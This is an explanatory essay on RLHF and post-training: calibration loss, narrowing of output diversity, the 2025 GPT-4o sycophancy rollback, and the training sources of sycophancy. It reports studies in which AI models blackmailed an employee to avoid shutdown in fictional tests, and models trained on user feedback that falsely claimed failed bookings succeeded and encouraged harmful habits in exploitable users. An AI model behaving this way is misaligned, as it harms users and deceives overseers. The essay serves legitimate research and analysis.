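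Human preferences play a smaller part in this than the term "RLHF" suggests. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, from June 2026, Lambert reviews InstructGPT's three steps and finds that nearly all of the original pieces have been replaced. Developers use few human-written demonstrations. They probably still use some human comparisons, but he guesses that synthetic data matters much more. Reward models still exist, though they are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers adds that DPO has largely disappeared from the leading recipes, which feed preferences into the reward instead.

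Many 2026 recipes also end by training a single student model to imitate several specialist models, each already trained in an area such as maths or coding. The student writes its own replies, and training moves its probability for each token towards that of the relevant specialist. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. If a specialist has had RLHF, the student picks up its learned preferences by imitating it.

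Using "RLHF" only for reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human judgments, the stages sort as follows.

| Training stage | Where the signal comes from | RLHF? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, PPO | Reward model fitted to human comparisons | Yes |
| Constitutional AI, second stage | Human comparisons for helpfulness, AI comparisons for harmlessness | In part |
| DPO on human comparisons | Human comparisons, no reinforcement learning | No, but it learns from the same data |
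| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning tasks | Automatic checks | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness | Reward model fitted to an AI's comparisons | Same procedure, different judge |
| Final training from specialists | The specialists' probabilities | No |

For the best-known products, outsiders often can't fill in such a table. Lambert writes that developers of the most complex models have not published full details of their training, and that ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training. Even when a company says it uses RLHF, outsiders may not know whether humans or an AI made the comparisons. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2026 that most of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was "standard chat-based RLHF data", but the company had been mixing human and AI comparisons since 2022.

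Developers now also often add worked reasoning to a base model's training data, which makes it harder to find out what RLHF changed by comparing the model before and after post-training. Lambert is unsure whether a base model with little ability to reason this way still exists.

### Learning more from each comparison

Some researchers are trying to reduce the number of human comparisons that training needs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 comparisons chosen during training to match the results of 200,000 collected in advance.

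Their method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts, and the policy writes 16 replies to each prompt. The reward model has 100 small extra networks whose predictions differ slightly, and the software selects the pair of replies on which they disagree most. Christiano and colleagues selected clips in a similar way in 2017, with mixed results. In one example, the user asks whether a remark about water in vegetables is positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would give the reward model almost no new information, so the software chose a pair in which one reply was "positive" and the other "Neutral".

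Earlier methods of this kind often improved for a while and then collapsed. Each reply's training signal was its predicted chance of winning the comparison minus one half, so a reply with an 80% chance got +0.3 and its rival got −0.3. Adding a small positive amount to every signal prevented the collapse. The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model, but this worked less well.

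The "human" choices in these experiments came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same model also produced the final test scores. The experiments showed a tenfold saving with this simulated judge, but the result still needs to be tested with people. The researchers also project that a million comparisons could match a billion collected in advance, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

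### Which training carries over

Comparisons can only teach a model about the situations they cover. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and some models blackmailed the employee over the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this behavior and for training that would prevent it.

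Anthropic's researchers considered three explanations for Claude's blackmail in fictional scenarios: that harmlessness training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that the behaviour had spread from training on other skills, or that harmlessness training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible, meaning that RLHF failed to remove the behaviour rather than creating it. Almost all of the harmlessness training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When placed in a story about an AI agent, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous AI. Two findings support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, and further reinforcement learning on harmlessness made experimental models behave better.

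The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on various kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

| Training examples | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

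The plain examples of good behaviour did little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Selecting them with the RLHF reward model worked even less well, probably because the reward model was unreliable in such unfamiliar situations. The advice examples resembled the tests much less, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, but they matched the larger set's result with 28 times less text. They also did better on a broader automated check of the model's behaviour. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (by now a long description of the character Anthropic wants it to have), the rate was 19%.

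In another experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary harmlessness chats also helped, even though the tools weren't useful in those chats.

Judging a model by the tests alone is risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why training on documents about the constitution works better than training on chats with the same content, and they acknowledge that such gaps in understanding limit how well they can predict what their methods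 will do in new settings.

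## GPT-4: lost calibration and narrower answers

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its size, training data and most of its training method secret, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after post-training. On the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people, the base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's skill at exams came mainly from pretraining.

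Post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But it also damaged the model's calibration, which exam scores don't measure. The base model's probabilities had been a good guide to whether its answers were right, and post-training made them much less reliable.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The researchers used the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token as its confidence in each option, rather than asking it to write how sure it was.

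The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of ten percentage points each. In every bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and then it averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose that 100 predictions fall into two bins. In the first, 60 predictions have an average confidence of 90%, but only 45 of them (75%) are correct, a gap of 0.15. In the second, 40 predictions have an average confidence of 55% and 22 of them (55%) are correct, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

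GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

An exam can easily miss this, because it is scored only on the answer the model picks. If the probability of the top answer goes from 60% to 95%, the score stays the same. ECE doesn't measure accuracy on its own, so a model that gave every option 25% on every question would have an ECE of zero even though its answers were no better than guessing.

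### Why rewards distort probabilities

Take a group of questions on which, as far as the model can tell, answer A is right 80% of the time and answer B 20%. Let q be the probability the model gives to A. Pretraining minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the text that actually follows. If that text contains the right answer, the average loss is

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is exactly 0.8. Statisticians call a loss like this a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities get the best score.

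If we replace the loss with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. This is highest when q is 1, so the best policy always answers A. Most users would want this too, since hardly anyone wants the less likely answer one time in five. But q now describes how often the model will say A, whereas under the loss it described how likely A was to be right.

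The KL penalty only slows this down. The formula for the KL optimum gives A odds of 4 exp(0.6/β), so q is 93% at β = 0.5 and 99.9% at β = 0.1, even though A is still right only 80% of the time.

So part of GPT-4's lost calibration may be harmless, provided that users can still find out how sure the model is by asking it. A reward could in principle favour answers that say "I'm about 80% sure" when that is accurate, but a labeller who sees a single answer can't tell whether it is.

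Reward models also seem to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, even when the answers are wrong, according to *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). The researchers used PPO to train versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had been through SFT but not RLHF. After this training, the models overstated their confidence more than before. Unlike the GPT-4 comparison, this one starts after SFT, so it isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

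Training can damage a model's calibration even without human labellers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares SFT, reinforcement learning with GRPO, and DPO on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using identical data. The rewards and preference pairs came from known correct answers rather than human judgments. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, and it restored calibration in a model that had lost it through earlier reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the model more accurate, which shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it didn't make the model much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

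### Calibration in newer models

The GPT-4 result is from 2023, but more recent models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models from 2024 and 2025 on MMLU, in both base and post-trained versions. The table gives the results for the post-trained models in their normal chat format.

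| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. The larger model in each family did better after post-training, so scale seems to help. The chat format accounts for only a small part of the rise in calibration error. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22 with the chat format and to 0.19 without it.

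Asking the models to state their confidence didn't help either. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the models rated each option separately and could give several of them high percentages. Earlier work had found that chat models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities, so the result probably depends a good deal on the models and on how they're asked.

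The post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. When the researchers moved the same answer into the user's message, confidence fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. Moving the answer is therefore a simple way to get a less inflated estimate.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compare base models with finished ones, so their results combine the effects of SFT and all later training. OpenAI's GPT-4 results also combine these effects, yet *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report as evidence that "instruction tuning and RLHF" hurt calibration, without saying how much each contributes.

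Post-trained models may still have something like the base model's internal confidence signal, even if their answers don't express it faithfully. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in a base model's internal activity that tracks confidence. Adding that direction to the post-trained model's activity changed the confidence it stated in all three model families tested.

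### A hundred answers to one prompt

Users of ChatGPT noticed early on that it repeated the same few jokes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, looked for similar repetition in longer answers. They had base models and their RLHF versions answer 80 short prompts 100 times each. They restricted the base models' random sampling more tightly so that both sets of answers had a similar variety of short phrases.

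The RLHF answers still had far more long passages in common. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt, and a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 words, about a sentence. When asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, one RLHF model used the same long phrases in the same order nearly every time, with varying text in between, while the base models' answers had no such repeated structure.

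Li and colleagues think the shared phrases work as an outline that keeps a long answer coherent. When an RLHF model wrote its own text, the most likely next token had an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity also predicted words a few tokens ahead more accurately for the RLHF model than for the base models.

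The RLHF models had become worse at predicting text they had not generated themselves. The researchers measured this by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity was higher after RLHF on web pages, scientific papers and news, and even on chat data much like the data used for preference training. Further training on those texts did not close the gap. OpenAI had mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to prevent roughly this kind of decline.

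Li and colleagues suspect that the trade-off is fundamental. A system that carries out a long plan needs to be able to predict its own next steps, while a good predictor of human writing has to allow for the full range of things people might write. If they are right, a model needs some of the narrowing to be useful. However, they mainly compare base models with finished ones, so SFT may have caused part of the narrowing.

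Some post-trained models can't vary their answers even when asked to. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which models had to choose evenly among several options. More than 94% of the calls produced the same option, although the models could describe an even distribution in words. In some cases the favoured option was over a million times as probable as the others. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, hardly helps with a gap that large, because a ratio of a million to one is still a thousand to one at a temperature of 2.

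### How much of the narrowing comes from RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the training stages separately on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF models performed better than SFT models on inputs unlike their training data, especially when the difference was large. But their outputs were less diverse. Answers to the same prompt varied less, and answers to different prompts were more alike, as if written in a single style. Because the comparison is with SFT models, this is direct evidence that RLHF narrows a model's answers beyond what imitation does.

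*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) also reports that adding RLHF to models that had already learned to follow instructions reduced the diversity of their outputs in most of the settings tested.

But SFT can do even more damage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

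| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think model's SFT data came from only two other models, which probably explains why SFT narrowed its answers so much. The Instruct model's data came from a wider mix of sources, and it kept more of its diversity until DPO. Reinforcement learning made little difference on average, but it relied on automatic checks, so these results don't directly show the effect of rewards learned from people. They show that a model can lose most of its variety before it is trained on preference comparisons.

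Part of the loss is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on a set of Python exercises, though 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) likewise finds that preference-tuned models keep more diversity if one counts only high-quality outputs. In creative writing, the finished Olmo models' stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time when judged by another language model, but they had lost 63% of their variety. Their content had become more alike even though their vocabulary was richer.

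### A taste for the familiar

The formula for the KL optimum explains some of the narrowing but not all of it. In the wine-stain example, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raised the share of the best-scoring reply from 34% to 95%. But replies with equal rewards keep their original ratio to one another at any β, so if a reward model gave a hundred jokes the same score, ChatGPT should still tell all of them.

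A real network may be unable to reach the optimum, a case that *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses for rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose training can reach only two policies. A broad one gives acceptable answers 95% of the time at a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model, and a narrow one that repeats a few safe answers reaches 99% at a divergence of 5. Subtracting β times the divergence gives final scores of 0.95 − β and 0.99 − 5β, so the broad policy wins if β is above 0.01 and the narrow one wins if it is below. With a small enough β, training therefore favours a slightly more reliable policy even when its answers are much less varied.

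Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the labellers' taste instead. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If labellers favour familiar text, then two equally good jokes do not get equal rewards. One can write the learned reward as the true quality of a reply plus a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = quality(y) + α log ρ(y)

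Here ρ(y) is the starting model's probability for the reply, a rough measure of how familiar it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(quality(y)/β)

The bias raises the original probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare replies to common ones. Suppose two equally good jokes start with shares of 60% and 40%, and the bias is weak (α = 0.1). At β = 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the first joke's share rises to 69%. At β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the exponent is 6 and the share rises to 92%.

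Zhang and colleagues found this bias in datasets of human preferences. It is a good explanation for narrowing during RLHF, even if the algorithm has no flaw. But it can't explain what happened to Olmo 3 during SFT, because SFT doesn't involve comparisons.

Their remedy is to ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that this works about as well as asking for many answers at once, or slightly worse. With GPT-4o and simple questions, a plain request for 100 answers covered 93% of the possibilities, and a request that also asked for probabilities covered 87%. With either request, the model can still give varied answers. That would be true whatever had caused the narrowing, so the remedy's success is weak evidence for the familiarity explanation.

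A shared preference for familiar text might also make different companies' models alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from many developers give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example and found that the responses do not form two clusters. They also object to the original work's baseline, which compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will always be more similar to each other than to a recipe for soup. Under a fairer test, much of the reported effect disappears, though some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer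 and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. Even if it is, similarity between finished models could come from overlapping pretraining text or from training on one another's outputs, so it is weak evidence about the effects of RLHF.

### The same question in other words

In comparisons that separate RLHF from SFT, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF can make a model's answers to a prompt less varied, and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that it can make the model's stated confidence less informative. The reduced variety counts against the idea that RLHF makes outputs vary, at least when someone repeats exactly the same prompt.

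Similar prompts may be a different matter. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2 with its RLHF version, Llama 2 Chat, on paraphrased questions. If a model responded only to the meaning of a question, its answers would follow the same distribution for every paraphrase. The chat model was further from this ideal than the base model. (Llama 2 Chat had SFT as well, so either stage could be responsible.)

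The formula for the optimum shows how a model can become more repeatable and more sensitive to wording at the same time. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to a question before RLHF. With one wording, the reward model scores "yes" higher by 0.2, and with another it scores "no" higher by 0.2. At β = 1, the trained model answers "yes" 55% of the time to the first wording and 45% to the second, a difference that few users would notice. At β = 0.05, the figures are 98% and 2%. Two answers to the same wording will then match about 96% of the time, and answers to the two different wordings will disagree just as often.

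## The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, even when that is false or against their interests. Users often reveal the answer they want by how they word a question. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two reports on what had gone wrong, so outsiders know more about the causes than they usually do when a deployed model's behaviour changes.

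### From release to rollback

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and by 2025 it was the default model. OpenAI updated it every few months with new post-training and expected the April update to be fairly subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that the model's intelligence and personality had improved.

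Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

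Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, which reduced the flattery without any retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. The April update had therefore made an existing problem much worse. Rolling back further would have removed improvements in maths, science and coding.

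### A reward from users' thumbs

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI already used rewards for things like correctness, helpfulness and safety in reinforcement learning, and the April update added one based on these ratings. OpenAI hasn't explained how it turned the ratings into a reward. If it trained a model to predict them, which seems likely, this was RLHF with users in place of labellers.

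Labellers follow written instructions and compare several replies, usually to someone else's question, while users rate a single reply to their own question, and only if they choose to. Users are also not neutral judges when the reply is about their own work, such as a poem they have written.

The update included fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not disclose what that signal measured or how much weight each reward had.

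The formula for the KL optimum shows how changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan, and before reinforcement learning the model is equally likely to write a frank reply or a flattering one. The frank reply's total reward is 0.7 higher, and each of three changes to the training would reduce this lead by 0.3. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives the frank reply 98% of the time if developers make any one of the changes, but only 12% of the time if they make all three. A company that tested each change alone would therefore see almost no flattery until it combined them. These numbers are invented, and the effects of real changes may not simply add up.

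OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment that retrains the model without the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on conversations users liked. It is also unclear how new the signal was. OpenAI's first report describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as already part of how it taught its models, while its second calls the reward "additional". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that a company with years of such data seemed to be using it this way for the first time.

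ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a long stretch of unrelated analytical text slightly lowered it. The profiles described invented people, and the study did not test ChatGPT's memory feature itself.

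### Why the tests favoured the update

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them down using tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with other users'. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return the next day.

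These trials measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward. A model trained to earn approval should get good ratings even if its answers are no better. The 2019 summarisers had a similar advantage, because the labellers who preferred their copied sentences also judged the results.

An experiment on the effects of flattery shows that users' approval can be misleading. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with people who gave advice online. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the people did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. When the Reddit community had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

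In one of the experiments, described in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made one version of the chatbot sycophantic and another not. Compared with people who talked to the other version, those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% higher on how right they had been and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic version would have won an A/B test that measured only quality ratings, trust and willingness to use the chatbot again.

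OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve users, also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, and its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged flattery. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

In the last check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model, and some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI maintains that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but agree that OpenAI released the update because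 the users in the trial liked it.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to run a trial phase for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates. It said it would revise how it uses feedback in training so that users' long-term satisfaction counts for more.

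The commercial incentive remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year.

### Hearts, thumbs and simulated users

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI has not. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three models that differed only in the weight of this reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Each model answered at least a million prompts from real users.

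The middle weight produced 9.7% more hearts and the highest weight 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the highest weight. With too much optimisation, the model began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left a heart when they said goodbye, so adding a farewell was an easy way to raise the predicted reward. The reward model also tended to score appropriate refusals low, because few users send a heart after a refusal.

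This is better evidence about cause than OpenAI's reports, because the models differed only in the weight given to user reactions. It shows that a reward based on those reactions can change a chatbot's manner without any change to memory or data. However, Meta's researchers didn't measure sycophancy directly, and users gave only about one heart per thousand messages.

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had warned that training on user feedback could lead to behavior worse than flattery. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users rewarded the chatbot for supporting their harmful habits, and it learned to encourage drug use and violence. In another, the tool for booking flights always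 failed, but users couldn't see the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Such a problem would barely change an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too, and adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores more than the behaviour. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the results show what such ratings can teach a model but don't measure how often this would happen with real users.

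### Do people prefer agreement to truth?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like it, so their comparisons of answers reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They first found sycophancy in all five assistants they examined, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

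The researchers then analysed 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected in 2022. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply the labeller chose. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful replies.

In a more direct test using 266 common misconceptions, the researchers had the reward model behind Claude 2 score replies that agreed with the user and replies that didn't. Agreement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. People also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing replies were unusually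 persuasive, because the researchers had used another reward model to select them from 4,096 attempts. On the other hand, the human judges didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, while a ChatGPT user clicking thumbs-up may well.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same preference in three sets of human comparisons, and distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement. The margin in the table is how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

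| Comparisons | Who judged | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Paid labellers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public, voting on replies | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it involves claims that deserve agreement. Chatbot Arena's voters are the exception, since they favoured agreement most when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This matters for the GPT-4o case because these voters resemble ChatGPT's users more than the other two groups do.

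A reward model that gives corrections higher rewards on average can still make a language model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition from the KL optimum. Agreement with a false claim becomes more common if the average of exp(r/β) is higher for the starting model's agreeing replies than for its correcting replies. A few replies with very high rewards can dominate this average because the exponential grows so fast.

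As an invented example, suppose a model starts out agreeing half the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Of the agreeing replies, the most charming 10% get 2 and the rest get 0, for an average of only 0.2. At β = 1, the averages of exp(r/β) are 2.7 for corrections and 1.6 for agreement, so training lowers agreement from 50% to 38%. At β = 0.25, which means stronger optimisation, the averages are 55 and 299, and training raises agreement from 50% to 85%. Stronger optimisation can thus reverse the effect of the same reward model, a problem related to the overoptimization that OpenAI had measured in 2020. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

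### Sycophancy before RLHF

A reward can amplify sycophancy only if the starting model already shows some. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this with questions on politics, philosophy and AI research, each preceded by a short user biography that revealed the user's opinion. Larger models tended to agree with the user more, and large models already did so before any RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as RLHF neither adding to this agreement nor removing it. The result differed for OpenAI's base models, which showed little or no sycophancy when the blogger nostalgebraist ran the AI-research questions on them in 2023.

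In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through every stage of training. The table shows their results, averaged over the three models.

| Test | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (50% is neutral) | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
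| Flatters or fails to challenge people seeking advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase on the second and third tests occurred by the end of SFT, before any preference training. In one model, SmolLM3, agreement with opinions had already risen during mid-training, an extra round of training on selected data before SFT. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest increases, nearly 12 points in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions, came during reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which used no human preferences.

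These results weaken the claim that RLHF is the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out RLHF as a cause. The preference stage in these models used DPO or a similar method rather than reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Much of their SFT data also came from leading commercial models that had learned from human preferences, so some of the sycophancy that appears with SFT could come indirectly from RLHF. Preference training can also transfer sycophancy between models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the choice of model that writes the replies for preference data can make the trained model more sycophantic, even if the data has nothing to do with agreeing.

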